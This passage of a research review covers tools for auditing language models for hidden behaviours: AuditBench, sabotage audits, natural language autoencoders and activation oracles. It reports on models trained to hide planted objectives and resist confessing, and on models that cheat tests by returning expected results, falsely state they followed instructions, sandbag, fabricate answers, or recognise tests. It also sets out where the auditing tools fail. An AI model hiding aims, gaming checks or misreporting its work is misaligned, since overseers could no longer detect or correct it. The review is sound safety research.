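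A later Anthropic exercise did include benign models. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026), a person working with an AI agent checked models for sabotage, identifying all three saboteurs and flagging neither of the two benign models. With so few models, the error rates remain almost unknown. If errors are independent, an auditor who wrongly flags 78% of benign models would still clear both about 5% of the time, and one who catches only 37% of saboteurs would catch all three about as often. The saboteurs also had not been trained to hide what they did, unlike the model whose objective Team 4 failed to find.

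## AuditBench: thirteen sets of tools tested on 56 altered models

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) again used an AI agent as the auditor, but gave it 56 altered models to search instead of one. They ran it 16 times on each model with each of 13 sets of tools, for a total of more than 11,000 searches. This allows a much more careful comparison of tools than four teams could. But the results show how much the tools help one AI agent, so they are only indirect evidence about human auditors.

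### The altered models

Each model is a copy of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional chatbot called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattering the user, appear in most conversations. Others appear only in a particular context. For example, some models give only positive feedback to researchers from Anthropic, and others express scepticism about AI regulation when specific laws come up.

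The researchers planted each behaviour in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations in which the chatbot showed the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones. They trained others on 40,000 invented documents that described PRISM-4 as having the behaviour, much as in the 2025 game.

Many of the models then admitted their planted behaviour too easily. Sheshadri and colleagues reported in March 2026 that models trained on conversations confessed on about 9% of test prompts, and models trained on documents on about 51%. The researchers therefore trained the models not to confess, using two methods. One only trained models to imitate answers that didn't reveal the behaviour. The other, called KTO, also penalized confessions and reduced the rates to about 1% and 2%. Combining 14 behaviours with two ways of planting them and two ways of hiding them gives 56 models.

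The researchers later found a bug in the KTO data. In about 11% of the examples, the text the model was supposed to imitate was a user's message instead of a chatbot's answer, so some models had learned to write the user's next message. The researchers corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated all the experiments. With conversation alone, the agent's overall success rate was 35.5% in the repeat, compared with about 37% in March.

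### Results by tool

The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from 2025. It could always talk to the target model and give it instructions. After writing 25,000 tokens, excluding tool output, it narrowed its suspicions to at most ten. Another model compared these with the planted behaviour, and the agent succeeded if any matched.

| Tool added to conversation | What it does | Success rate |
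|---|---|---|
| Generated text openings | Another model writes varied openings, and the target continues them as plain text | 58.0% |
| Generated conversations | Another model writes varied contexts, and the target writes the user's next message | 53.2% |
| Generated prefills | Another model writes questions and the start of each answer, and the target continues | 51.6% |
| None | The agent only converses with the target | 35.5% |
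| The same three techniques without a helper | The agent writes each prompt itself | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Petri | Another agent tests the target in advance and supplies 50 conversations | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | Software pushes the target's activations in a direction associated with honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools need no access to activations. The techniques they use did not help the agent when it had to write the prompts itself, so the benefit came from the helper model. Part of that benefit may be the number of answers, since one call to the helper can return 100 answers from the target, and these did not count towards the agent's 25,000 tokens.

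*Pando* (2026) objects that AuditBench does not limit the number of black-box queries, which makes it hard to isolate what interpretability contributes. This matters more to researchers studying what activations reveal than to an auditor choosing between tools. An auditor who can easily run enough prompts to find a flaw doesn't need access to the model's internals.

Five of the 13 sets included a tool that uses the model's internals. Two of these tools steered the model, one towards honesty and the other towards the state it is in when its answer begins like a confession. The other three were SAEs, activation oracles (models that answer questions about another model's activations) and the logit lens, which converts a middle layer's activations into the words the model would predict if it stopped at that layer.

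These tools helped most with models that had learned from documents and had been trained to keep quiet only by imitation. On those models, the average success rate was 46.9% with the five tools and 40.2% with conversation alone. On models trained on conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. Activation oracles and confession steering were the strongest of the five, and each beat conversation alone on 8 of the 14 behaviours. SAEs and the logit lens helped little on any type of model.

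The design limited what SAEs could contribute. The agent received one fixed list of SAE features from 50 general questions, such as what the model was hiding, and could not choose other text for the SAE to analyse. Software had already removed features that looked generic or incoherent. The oracles and the logit lens worked from the same fixed questions. In the 2025 human game, the researcher who found the documents in 90 minutes had written the prompt for the SAE. AuditBench therefore shows that a ready-made list of features helped this agent little, but an auditor who can direct the tool might do better.

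### Opposition to AI regulation

The most striking result for interpretability came from a model that had learned from documents to oppose AI regulation and been trained by imitation to hide it. In the original results, the agent found the behaviour in none of 16 runs with conversation alone, 3 with SAEs, 5 with confession steering and 14 (88%) with activation oracles.

The SAE runs show how a feature can become a useful lead. The list included features for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government. The agent then asked the model about AI policy until it showed a bias against regulating AI in particular. (A caption in the March summary attributes this example to the model that praises Anthropic researchers, but the paper identifies it as the model that opposes regulation.)

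Two facts limit what the 88% shows. The helper model's generated conversations succeeded in all 16 runs, and they need no activations. The researchers had also used this model, along with 11 others, to choose settings for their tools. For example, they set the SAE's filter at the level that produced the most useful output on those 12 models. The tools may therefore work less well on models outside those 12.

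None of the tools that use internals helped with the model that praised Anthropic researchers. Generated conversations revealed the behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the version trained on documents and in all 16 on the version trained on conversations. When the model had to write a user's message, it often invented a user who worked at Anthropic. This prompted the agent to compare how the model answered people from different AI companies, which exposed the favouritism.

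### From evidence to the right conclusion

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without the agent. They showed each tool's output to another AI model that knew the planted behaviour, and asked it whether the output would help an auditor who did not. Some tools that did well on this test did not help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and suggest three causes.

One problem is that the agent used good tools too little. When it could make the target write user messages, it typically did so only 5 to 10 times before going back to ordinary questions. When it could write the start of the target's answer, it often chose words the target would probably have used anyway. A helper model that generates up to 100 prompts at once largely removes this problem.

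Tools can also distract the agent with false leads. Honesty steering often produced confessions to faults the models did not have, and the agent spent its time investigating them. Petri's conversations were real evidence, but they could also hinder the agent. With them, it identified the habit of deferring to users in 41 of 64 runs, compared with 17 for conversation alone. But it found the animal welfare behaviour in only 37 of 64 runs, compared with 60 without Petri, apparently because it relied on the transcripts and explored less.

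The last cause is that recognizing evidence for a known behaviour is easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that just returned the expected test results. The SAE produced a feature for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which was a good clue. But the agent asked general questions about puzzles and code, and never tested whether the model cheated.

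This last problem is easy to overlook because the judge knows the answer. A researcher who knows that a model cheats on tests will see at once why a feature about programming contests matters, while an auditor sees it as one of many features. The size of the gap for human auditors is unknown. They might be better than Haiku 4.5 at pursuing an odd clue, but they would take longer to read hundreds of features.

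### Ten guesses and no sound models

The success rates measure the ability to find leads. An agent that submits ten suspicions succeeds if one is right, even if the other nine are wrong. If it always submitted ten and only one could be right, a success rate of 58% would mean that about 6% of its suspicions were correct. The instructions encouraged long lists by telling the agent to keep even low-confidence candidates, provided it had tested them against similar prompts.

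Some of the other suspicions may describe odd behaviours that Llama already had. The researchers did not remove these, so the agent could report a real problem and get no credit for it. Either way, a human auditor would have to check the whole list.

The scores are also not corrected for lucky guesses. An agent that never spoke to the target might still include flattery and self-promotion in its ten guesses, because they are obvious things to suspect in a chatbot. Running such an agent would show how much of the 35.5% comes from the investigation.

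AuditBench shares a more serious limit for verification with the 2025 game. Every model has a planted behaviour, and the agent knew this from its instructions. An agent could list ten suspicions about every model, well founded or not, without lowering its score, so the results don't provide a false-alarm rate. Running the same agent on unaltered Llama, and allowing it to report no flaw, would be a first step towards measuring that rate.

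### How training changes the difficulty

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. With generated text openings, it succeeded on 86.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned to keep quiet by imitation, and on 82.6% of runs on document-trained models that had learned to do so through KTO. Half of the 56 models learned from documents and the overall success rate was 58%, so the rate on models trained on conversations works out to only about 31%. On the hardest models, which had learned from conversations and then gone through KTO, the agent often did worse with extra tools than when it could only talk to the model.

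One likely reason is that a model trained on written descriptions of its behaviour can repeat them when it continues plain text. Few real models will have been trained on 40,000 documents about their own flaw, so the lower figure is probably a better guide to real audits. But Sheshadri and colleagues say nobody knows which kind of training best represents future models, and they recommend testing tools on models trained in many different ways.

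AuditBench also did not ensure that each behaviour was equally strong in all its versions, so some models may have been easier to audit because they misbehaved more often. Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Organism Lottery*, controlled for this in 61 much smaller models with harmless quirks, such as bringing up submarines in military conversations. They adjusted the training until different versions showed a quirk at similar rates. Activation oracles, steering and the logit lens still worked much better on some versions than on others, and no training method consistently produced the models that were easiest to interpret.

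Two patterns in those results suggest that tests on altered models can overstate how well interpretability tools work. The tools often recovered the quirk less well when the researchers mixed it into a stage of the model's original training, which is more realistic than adding it afterwards. They generally did much worse still on models that had picked up the quirk by imitating another altered model's answers.

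Training can also make the tools look worse than they are. In *How to train your model organism*, Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026) examined 19 of the small altered models and found that the logit lens revealed less about those whose general abilities had suffered more. Its performance had a correlation of 0.76 with the models' scores on a general knowledge test. Such damage might partly explain the logit lens's poor results on AuditBench. Severe damage seems unlikely, however, because the three retrained models that Sheshadri and colleagues checked kept on average 95.4% of the original Llama's performance on instruction-following tests. Their answers did sometimes wander off topic or include invented facts.

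Neither study shows whether gains measured on planted behaviours carry over to flaws that arise in ordinary training, which Karvonen and colleagues say is unclear.

### Later tools

Tools that read activations did not outperform the others, even though the researchers had trained their models to resist prompts that sought a confession and had not trained them against those tools. In the comments on *AuditBench* at LessWrong, a forum for AI safety, one reader called this result a "meaningful negative update" about this use of interpretability. Another agreed that it was bad news for existing methods but thought that much better ones might still exist.

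A later version of honesty steering supports the second reader, at least for models trained on documents. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) used new examples to find the honesty direction and applied it differently. On the two groups of document-trained models, the agent's success rate was 83% to 91%, compared with 42% to 44% without steering and 35% to 39% with the original honesty tool. These changes turned one of the worst methods into one about as good as generated text openings, but the test did not include the harder models trained on conversations.

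In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small add-on that makes an altered model describe what it has learned. They trained it on nearly 600 other altered models whose behaviours they knew. With it, AuditBench's standard agent succeeded in 59% of runs, compared with 53% for the next-best method in that study and 44% for the best earlier tool that used model internals. However, generated text openings reached 58% in the repeated AuditBench experiments, so the adapter's advantage may be very small. The adapter produced a correct description at least once for 50 of the 56 models (89%), and the agent's lower score is another sign that it could not always pick out the right answer.

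On the open copy of the model from the 2025 game, the adapter drew out 16 of the 52 reward-model biases, compared with 2 without it. But the model never stated its underlying aim of pleasing reward models, so an auditor would still have had to infer that aim from the biases.

Shenoy and colleagues also report something that AuditBench's main results lack, a false-alarm rate for a particular claim. Two models from an earlier auditing game had learned to sandbag, which means to do badly on purpose in tests of ability. With the adapter, 33.0% of their responses described sandbagging. So did 15.8% of responses from AuditBench models, which do not sandbag. If one model in ten sandbags, a single such response raises the probability from 10% to about 19%:

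(0.10 × 0.330) / (0.10 × 0.330 + 0.90 × 0.158) ≈ 0.19

That justifies further investigation but is far from verification. The estimate also comes from only two sandbagging models, and the comparison models had other flaws, so the rate could be different for models without flaws.

A method from November 2026 tests for a specific suspected behaviour, which brings it closer to verifying a claim. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) briefly train a model on examples of the suspected behaviour while allowing only a small share of its adjustable numbers to change. A model that already has the tendency should pick it up more readily than one that does not. They tested seven smaller AuditBench models that clearly showed their planted behaviours, with an unaltered model as the control. The examples only had to be related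 to the behaviour. For the model altered to oppose AI regulation, they were answers that dismissed safety checks and urged rapid release of new models. The altered models learned more readily than the control, most clearly when 10% to 20% of the adjustable numbers could change.

The method also worked on a flaw that nobody had planted. An earlier search had found prompts that made the released model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B claim to have run code when it had not. With only 5% of the numbers free to change, the model reached 64% of the level that unrestricted training produced for this behaviour. It reached 0% for angry outbursts and recommending hard drugs, two behaviours the search had not found. This is promising, but an auditor has to suspect the right behaviour first and would need to test many more sound and flawed models to calculate an error rate. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method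 with other tools in a realistic audit.

As of December 2026, nobody seems to have published a trial of these tools with human auditors on AuditBench. In Anthropic's exercise with three saboteur models and two benign ones, a person worked alongside an AI agent, but the aim was to test a whole audit, not to compare tools. AuditBench would suit a human trial because anyone can download its models, which cover 14 behaviours. One person could audit several models, some with a tool and some without, and never face the same behaviour twice.

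## Translating a model's internal states into English

An SAE gives an auditor a list of labelled features to interpret, while a natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a model's internal states in English sentences. Anthropic published the NLA method in May 2026 and has used it to audit its own models before release. The sentences are easy to read, but they often contain false claims.

### How the method works

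An NLA consists of two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into text, and the reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues train them in three steps:

1. They run ordinary text through the model under study, whose weights stay fixed, and save activations from one layer, usually about two thirds of the way through.
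2. Claude Opus 4.5 reads the text that led to each activation and writes a summary of what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at that point. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activations from the summaries. Without this warm start, the verbaliser writes nonsense, because it has never received an activation in place of a word.
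3. The verbaliser writes its own explanations of new activations. The reconstructor sees only the text and tries to rebuild each activation. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser when the result is close to the original, and the reconstructor learns from its errors. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style of the warm start.

The researchers measure success by the fraction of variance explained (FVE). If h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction and h̄ the average activation, then

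FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Suppose always guessing the average activation gives an error of 0.5, and the reconstructions have an error of 0.15. The FVE is then 1 − 0.15/0.5 = 0.7. The warm start typically reaches an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished NLAs for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

### Why a false explanation can score well

The training rewards text that helps the reconstructor find the right activation, whether or not the text is true. Šekrst and Geld give an example of an explanation that makes two claims: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If someone replaced the second with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, the score would change only to the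 extent that the new wording changed the reconstruction. A good score therefore shows that the text identifies the activation, but not that it correctly describes what the activation does.

*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) proves the related result that no reconstruction score can rule out a consistent swap of words. If the verbaliser always wrote "copyright" for "trademark" and the reverse, and the reconstructor swapped them back, every reconstruction would be as accurate as before, but a person would read the wrong word.

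The warm start and the penalty make such private codes less likely. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also paraphrased explanations, shuffled their parts and translated them into French, which made the reconstructions only slightly worse. This is good evidence against an elaborate code, although a consistent swap of two words might survive a paraphrase.

The warm start can also make explanations less plausible. Denamganaï cites an experiment by Michael Zhang and Alex Turner that warm-started an NLA on implausible explanations. Its reconstruction score ended up nearly the same as a normal NLA's, but it made about a tenth as many plausible claims. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) therefore judges the faithfulness of each claim instead of scoring the whole explanation.

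### From Russian answers to faulty training data

An explanation that might be false can still be a useful lead if the auditor can check it another way. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English requests in another language. One request mentioned vodka, and the model answered in Russian. The NLA's explanations referred to Russian well before the word "vodka", and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed it to "champagne".

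Fraser-Taliente and colleagues examined five conversations in which the model had switched to Russian, Chinese, Korean, Arabic or Spanish. In each, the explanations repeatedly mentioned that language long before the switch and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. The model seemed to be treating the user as a foreign speaker, even though the request was in English. This suggested that some training examples might pair a request translated into English with an answer left in its original language. The researchers later found such examples in the training data.

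Anyone with the data can inspect the faulty examples as evidence, whether or not they trust the NLA. An outside auditor without the data could have formed the same suspicion but could not have confirmed it this way. The case also has no comparison group, so it does not show how long the search would have taken without the NLA.

An auditor who can change a model's activations can also check an explanation that way. In one experiment, a user asked Claude Opus 4.6 for an odd number, while the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's explanation, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at one token. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a random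 change to its activation.

This shows that the activation affected the choice. Šekrst and Geld point out that it does not show whether the activation was a belief about rewards, a record of the instructions or a tendency towards a particular answer, since all three could respond in the same way. The behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

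### An audit without the training data

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also tested NLAs on the 2025 model with the hidden aim of pleasing reward models. The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which they chose because it had no knowledge of the earlier auditing game. The agent could talk to the model, and in different runs it also had an NLA, an SAE or a search tool for training data. To win, it had to show that the model knew its reward-model biases were a documented phenomenon.

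The researchers trained both the natural language autoencoder (NLA) and the sparse autoencoder on general text, without the invented documents about reward models. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), a summary for general readers, reports that agents with no access to training data won 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools.

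When the agent succeeded, it typically got the model to show an odd habit, such as putting chocolate in a recipe, and applied the NLA to the answer. Some of the explanations described the habit as a known reward-model bias, most often those for the token that opens the model's turn.

The benefit depended on what else the agent had:

| Training data the agent could search | Effect of the NLA | Effect of the SAE |
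|---|---|---|
| None | More wins | No reliable gain |
| All of it | More wins | No reliable gain |
| Only the pretraining collection, which held the invented documents | No gain | No reliable gain |

Agents did better with only the pretraining collection than with all the data. With all of it, they mostly searched the later training examples, apparently because they expected to find the cause there. The NLA mainly helped agents connect an odd habit to its cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

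This is good evidence that an NLA can reveal something that conversation and an SAE miss, but it is still a weak tool for verification. If runs were independent and each had a 13% chance of winning, ten runs would have about a 75% chance of at least one win. The auditor would also have eight or nine failed reports and no simple way to tell which report was right. The experiment tested one altered model, so it gives no false-alarm rate.

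The result also depended on which layer the NLA read, and an auditor might not know which to choose. The successful NLA read a layer just before the middle of the model. Explanations from NLAs that read a layer two thirds of the way through mentioned individual biases but not reward models. Researchers had already found a relevant feature near the middle of this model, but an auditor of an unfamiliar model would not have that finding as a guide.

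The verbaliser may have supplied some of the answer from its own knowledge. It started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights held what that model had learned from the invented documents. *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) cites research showing that a verbaliser's text can reflect what the verbaliser itself knows. This matters less to an auditor asking what the model has learned, since the copy learned the same things, than to one asking what the model was using at a particular moment, since the verbaliser could add a fact that the activation did not contain.

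### Signs that a model recognizes a test

Developers often test models in invented scenarios, such as one where a model could blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. Good behaviour in such a test is less reassuring if the model behaves differently because it recognizes the test. Researchers call this recognition "evaluation awareness". A model sometimes mentions it in its written reasoning, but it could also recognize a test without saying so. In one blackmail test, Claude Opus 4.6 did not mention any suspicion, but an NLA explanation included the phrase "constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

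To measure this, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses in each transcript and generated an explanation for each token. They flagged a transcript if a separate grader model judged that at least one of its 50 explanations referred to a test. Two researchers graded 186 explanations by hand and agreed with the grader model on 97% of them.

| Transcripts | Share flagged |
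|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark | 26% |
| Test of destructive actions while coding | 16% |
| Anthropic's internal coding conversations | 4% (2 of 50) |
| Ordinary Claude.ai conversations | Under 1% |

In the destructive-coding test, the model never said it suspected a test. The grader flagged 2 of 50 coding conversations (4%), but both were about designing evaluations, so the topic had triggered the flags. The researchers used this 4% as an approximate noise floor, though with so few transcripts the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. NLA-measured awareness was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never voiced any awareness.

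Nobody can observe directly whether a model recognizes a test, so the researchers tried three changes that should affect it:

- They compared evaluations with real use, and the measure was usually higher on evaluations.
- They pushed the model's activations towards or away from a direction associated with being told about a test. In all six evaluations where they tried both, the measure rose or fell as expected.
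- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic. The measure stayed the same or fell in every case, although several of the differences could be due to chance.

Šekrst and Geld accept that some internal state tracks the difference between tests and real use. They argue that this state need not be a belief about being tested, because a state that tracked artificial wording or benchmark formatting would respond to the same changes. One explanation that was counted as showing awareness described the text only as "consistent with swebench task format". A model could recognize a familiar format without changing its behaviour. The steering experiment is harder to explain by format, since the prompts stayed the same, but the added direction might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief about being tested.

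Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that the scale is uncalibrated. A score of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. The score also depends on how many tokens the researchers read. If each explanation independently has a 0.5% chance of mentioning a test, the share of transcripts flagged is

1 − (1 − 0.005)ⁿ

for n tokens. This is 5% for 10 tokens, 22% for 50 and 63% for 200. The measure is therefore best for comparing two versions of the same evaluation with the same number of tokens.

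The NLA can also miss suspicion that the model states openly, as it sometimes did in the blackmail test. The researchers had sampled only 50 of several thousand tokens, but even explanations of tokens right next to the written suspicion did not include it. A low score is therefore weak evidence that a model did not recognize a test.

An auditor could also ask the model whether the conversation was a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues prefer the NLA because the question might prompt the model to work out something it had not noticed earlier, and the model might lie. These arguments are reasonable, but the researchers did not show that the NLA gives more accurate answers.

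### Invented details

NLA explanations often include confabulations, which are false statements that read like findings. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked the explanations' claims about the text the model had been reading and found that claims about its theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations. For example, an explanation of a passage on Korean historical records correctly gave the subject but named a chronicle that the passage did not mention.

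The researchers also found that claims were more likely to be true when they recurred in the explanations of nearby tokens. Repetition is a weak check, because neighbouring activations share much of their information and the same verbaliser translates them all. On average, deleting a true claim harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to be used to check whether an individual claim was true.

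All these checks concern statements about the text that a reader could verify by looking at it, so they do not show how often an NLA is wrong about a model's reasons or plans. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, for example, the model had instructions not to use macros in a script, but it used one anyway and added a variable stating that it had not. The NLA's explanations described this variable as a way to mislead a grader. An auditor could tell from the script alone that the statement was false, so the NLA added only a motive, which is the hardest part to check.

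Lek and colleagues found that confabulation can get worse with training. They repeated the method on three open models and used another AI model to compare each claim with the source text. As reconstruction improved, an index combining unsupported claims and writing defects also rose, with correlations of 0.78 for Qwen2.5-7B, 0.96 for Gemma-3-12B and 0.90 for Apertus-v1.5-8B. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found a roughly constant rate of false claims in their Claude NLAs, so the increase may depend on the model or on how errors are counted.

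For the four NLAs that Anthropic released for open models, the source text contradicted or did not support 76% to 93% of the claims in the explanations. An unsupported claim is not necessarily false, but some errors were obvious. One source text gave a singer's real name as Di'Jonn Grizzell, and the explanation gave three wrong names. Still, the explanations contained enough correct clues for an AI judge, using them alone, to pick the text's true continuation from ten options at least 96% of the time.

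Lek and colleagues think the reward is partly to blame, because it gives no credit for some useful information. Suppose an activation could point north, south, east or west with equal probability. An explanation that rules out east and west is informative, but north and south still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best estimate is no better than before. Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds random noise to the activation and rewards explanations that help to remove it. If the noisy activation points roughly north-east, an explanation that rules out east helps to recover the original.

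| Model | Unsupported or contradicted claims, standard training | With Flow-NLA |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 84% | 72% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 78% | 61% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81% | 73% |

Flow-NLA kept most of the gains in usefulness. But it does not reward truth either, and most claims still lacked support.

### Telling a true account from a false one

Although the details of an explanation are unreliable, the explanation as a whole might still help an auditor tell a true account of a conversation from a false one. Denamganaï tested this with 96 conversations for Qwen2.5-7B and 93 for Gemma-3-12B. For each conversation, a language model wrote one true account of some aspect of it, such as what the user wanted, and up to eight false versions that each changed one or two details. An AI judge then read the NLA's explanation of one activation near the end of the conversation and tried to pick the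 true account.

The judge might do better than chance by noticing how the accounts differ from one another, so Denamganaï also gave it explanations from the wrong conversation as a baseline. The score is

gain = (accuracy with the right explanation − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

where accuracy is the chance that the judge ranks the true account above a false one. For example, a baseline of 0.56 and an accuracy of 0.615 give a gain of about 12%.

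That gain was for Qwen, and the gain for Gemma was about 25%. When the judge read the conversation itself, the gain was 92% to 100%, so the task was easy with the transcript. Explanations were much better at showing which conversation an activation came from, with gains of 58% to 74% for Qwen across several methods. Šekrst and Geld's argument would predict this pattern.

The test was demanding, because one activation may not hold every detail of a conversation, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend reading several tokens for themes. An auditor with the transcript would also not need an NLA for such facts. Denamganaï therefore ran a second test, on whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question, which the transcript could not show. Denamganaï determined the correct verdict by running the model again without the hint. A simple probe could detect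 from the activation whether the hint had caused the answer, but the NLA's explanations never mentioned the hint, and judges who read them recovered little of this information.

### Attempts to make NLAs more reliable

Bazzani and Mossing (2026) address several of these problems in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*. They built an NLA for Qwen3-8B that reads several layers and earlier tokens. At the end of training, they added a short phase in which an AI judge rewarded true claims about the text and penalized false ones. Mossing, who works at Anthropic, also helped develop the original method.

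This training phase made checkable claims substantially more accurate. In an earlier attempt that used the same reward throughout training, the explanations became vague, which is an easy way to avoid errors. The judge ignored claims about the model's inner state because it could not check them, so the improvement does not show that explanations of a model's reasons became more accurate.

Bazzani and Mossing also found that all their measures improved in the first 100 of 500 training rounds. After that, reconstruction continued to improve, but explanations became worse at revealing how the model had solved maths problems and when a book was written. This supports the critics' point that better reconstruction does not always make explanations more useful.

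In another test, Qwen3-8B had to judge when a book passage was written, how old a blogger was, or what a writer's native language was. It was usually more accurate when it read NLA explanations of its own activations than when it read the original text. So the explanations brought out information that the model held but did not report well. But Claude Opus 4.8 was much more accurate than Qwen from the text alone, and an outside auditor could have a stronger model read the text instead.

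The new NLA was no better at showing whether a misleading hint had caused a wrong answer. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that the activations may hold little information about what a model would have done otherwise, and note that Karvonen and colleagues' predictors did no better with NLAs. Denamganaï's probe results suggest that, at least in two other models, the activations held this information but it was missing from the NLA's output. Auditors would need to know which explanation is right, because better training could solve the problem only if the activations hold the information.

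The most useful test for verification checked whether explanations described a model's made-up answers as fake. Researchers gave Qwen3-8B 62 office tasks that it could not complete for lack of information, and kept the cases in which it reliably made up an answer without saying so. When the transcript contained no made-up answer, about 1% of explanations still described the answer as fake. This gives auditors a known false-alarm rate for a specific claim, but only for one small model and a narrow kind of task. The detection rate also varied greatly between training runs. An auditor would have to limit how many explanations they read per transcript, because if the errors were independent, 50 explanations of an honest transcript would produce at least one false alarm about 40% of the time.

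Fraser-Taliente and colleagues advise auditors to treat explanations as hypotheses and confirm them by other methods. Šekrst and Geld reply that this confirmation is hardest to get for evaluation awareness and hidden aims, which are the main reasons to use an NLA. They propose that audit reports separate the text that identifies an activation from claims about what the activation does. They also want reports to give the share of checkable claims that are false, and to mark any claim about a model's reasons as a hypothesis until someone has changed the activation and seen the predicted effect. An auditor could do much of this by editing one claim and using the reconstructor, as in the experiment with odd numbers.

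### Reading altered copies of a model

Training an NLA takes a lot of computing power. For Gemma-3-27B, the reinforcement learning took a day and a half on 16 high-end processors. Auditors could avoid repeating this training if one NLA worked on every fine-tuned copy of a model (a copy trained further for a particular purpose).

*Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (Torrielli, Barmina et al., 2026) tested NLAs on 12 copies of four open models. Each copy had learned to hint at a secret word ("moon", "ship" or "snow") without saying it. NLAs trained on the original models named the secret word at 14% to 27% of token positions. When the copies read the same text, which contained none of the words, the NLAs named the right word at 12% to 25% of positions and another copy's word at no more than 2.8%. Because the text was the same each time, the NLAs cannot have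 got the word from it, which is strong evidence that their explanations can carry information from the activations.

In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) measured how well the reconstructions remained accurate on 20 such copies of each model. The table shows the average change in FVE from the original model.

| Model | Prompts about the secret word | Neutral prompts |
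|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +0.10 | +0.09 |
| Gemma-3-12B | −0.02 | +0.05 |
| Gemma-3-27B | −0.05 | +0.05 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.31 | −0.08 |

On the largest model, reconstruction fell most on the prompts that mattered most to an audit, although it had started from a higher level. The NLA was unusable on Qwen2.5-Coder, which had much heavier further training on code. An auditor should therefore measure reconstruction on the copy being audited before relying on an old NLA, though good reconstruction does not guarantee that the text is true.

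Blasi Núñez and colleagues also subtracted the original model's activation from each altered copy's and had the NLA describe the difference. The descriptions revealed most of the secret words, but they often included "book" for every copy. An auditor who tested only the copy whose secret word was "book" would have counted that mention as a success.

They then tried the method on three copies trained on harmful material, such as bad medical advice. An AI agent used the output to guess what the training had been about, and another model graded the guesses from 1 to 5. The average grade was 2.7 with the NLA, 3.2 with an activation oracle and 3.6 with an older method that combines several ways of reading the difference. An agent with only black-box access scored 1.8, but it could send just five prompts. Black-box methods did much better in AuditBench, where they could generate hundreds of answers.

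Reading the NLA's explanations of a long transcript is also slow, because it writes a paragraph for each token. Torrielli and colleagues trained a simple program to select tokens, such as the markers just before the model's reply, by their place in the conversation. They counted a reading as successful if it turned up one explanation about the threat. On three of four datasets, reading the explanations for 5% of tokens succeeded at least 96% as often as reading them all. On the fourth, which contained lies, the figure was 81%. The program was trained on similar transcripts with known threats, and the researchers counted relevant explanations without checking whether they were true.

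### Errors of activation oracles

Activation oracles learn from activations paired with questions and known answers. An auditor who already has a claim to check can conveniently ask a specific question, such as whether the model recognizes that it is being tested, but the question can suggest an answer.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained several oracles and found that rewording a question could change their scores by 10 percentage points in either direction. "Why did the assistant answer with this?" and "Did the assistant answer this way out of ethical concern?" gave different results on the same task. In a case about bypassing electronic locks, one oracle invented a story about users choosing a memorable brand name. Some oracles that had first learned to reproduce nearby text tried to do that instead of answering the question. The researchers used a simple training recipe with a narrow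 set of questions, so better oracles may make fewer of these errors.

Oracles also did not solve the problem of telling true accounts from false ones. In Denamganaï's test on Gemma, an oracle's answer gave a gain of 19%, slightly less than the NLA's. He had the oracle read a layer it had not been trained on and gave it only the general request "Describe this text", so a specific question might have worked better. An auditor who asks specific questions could check whether they suggest their own answers by wording each one in several ways and asking the same questions about a model known not to have the flaw.

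## Outside evaluators of frontier models in 2025 and 2026

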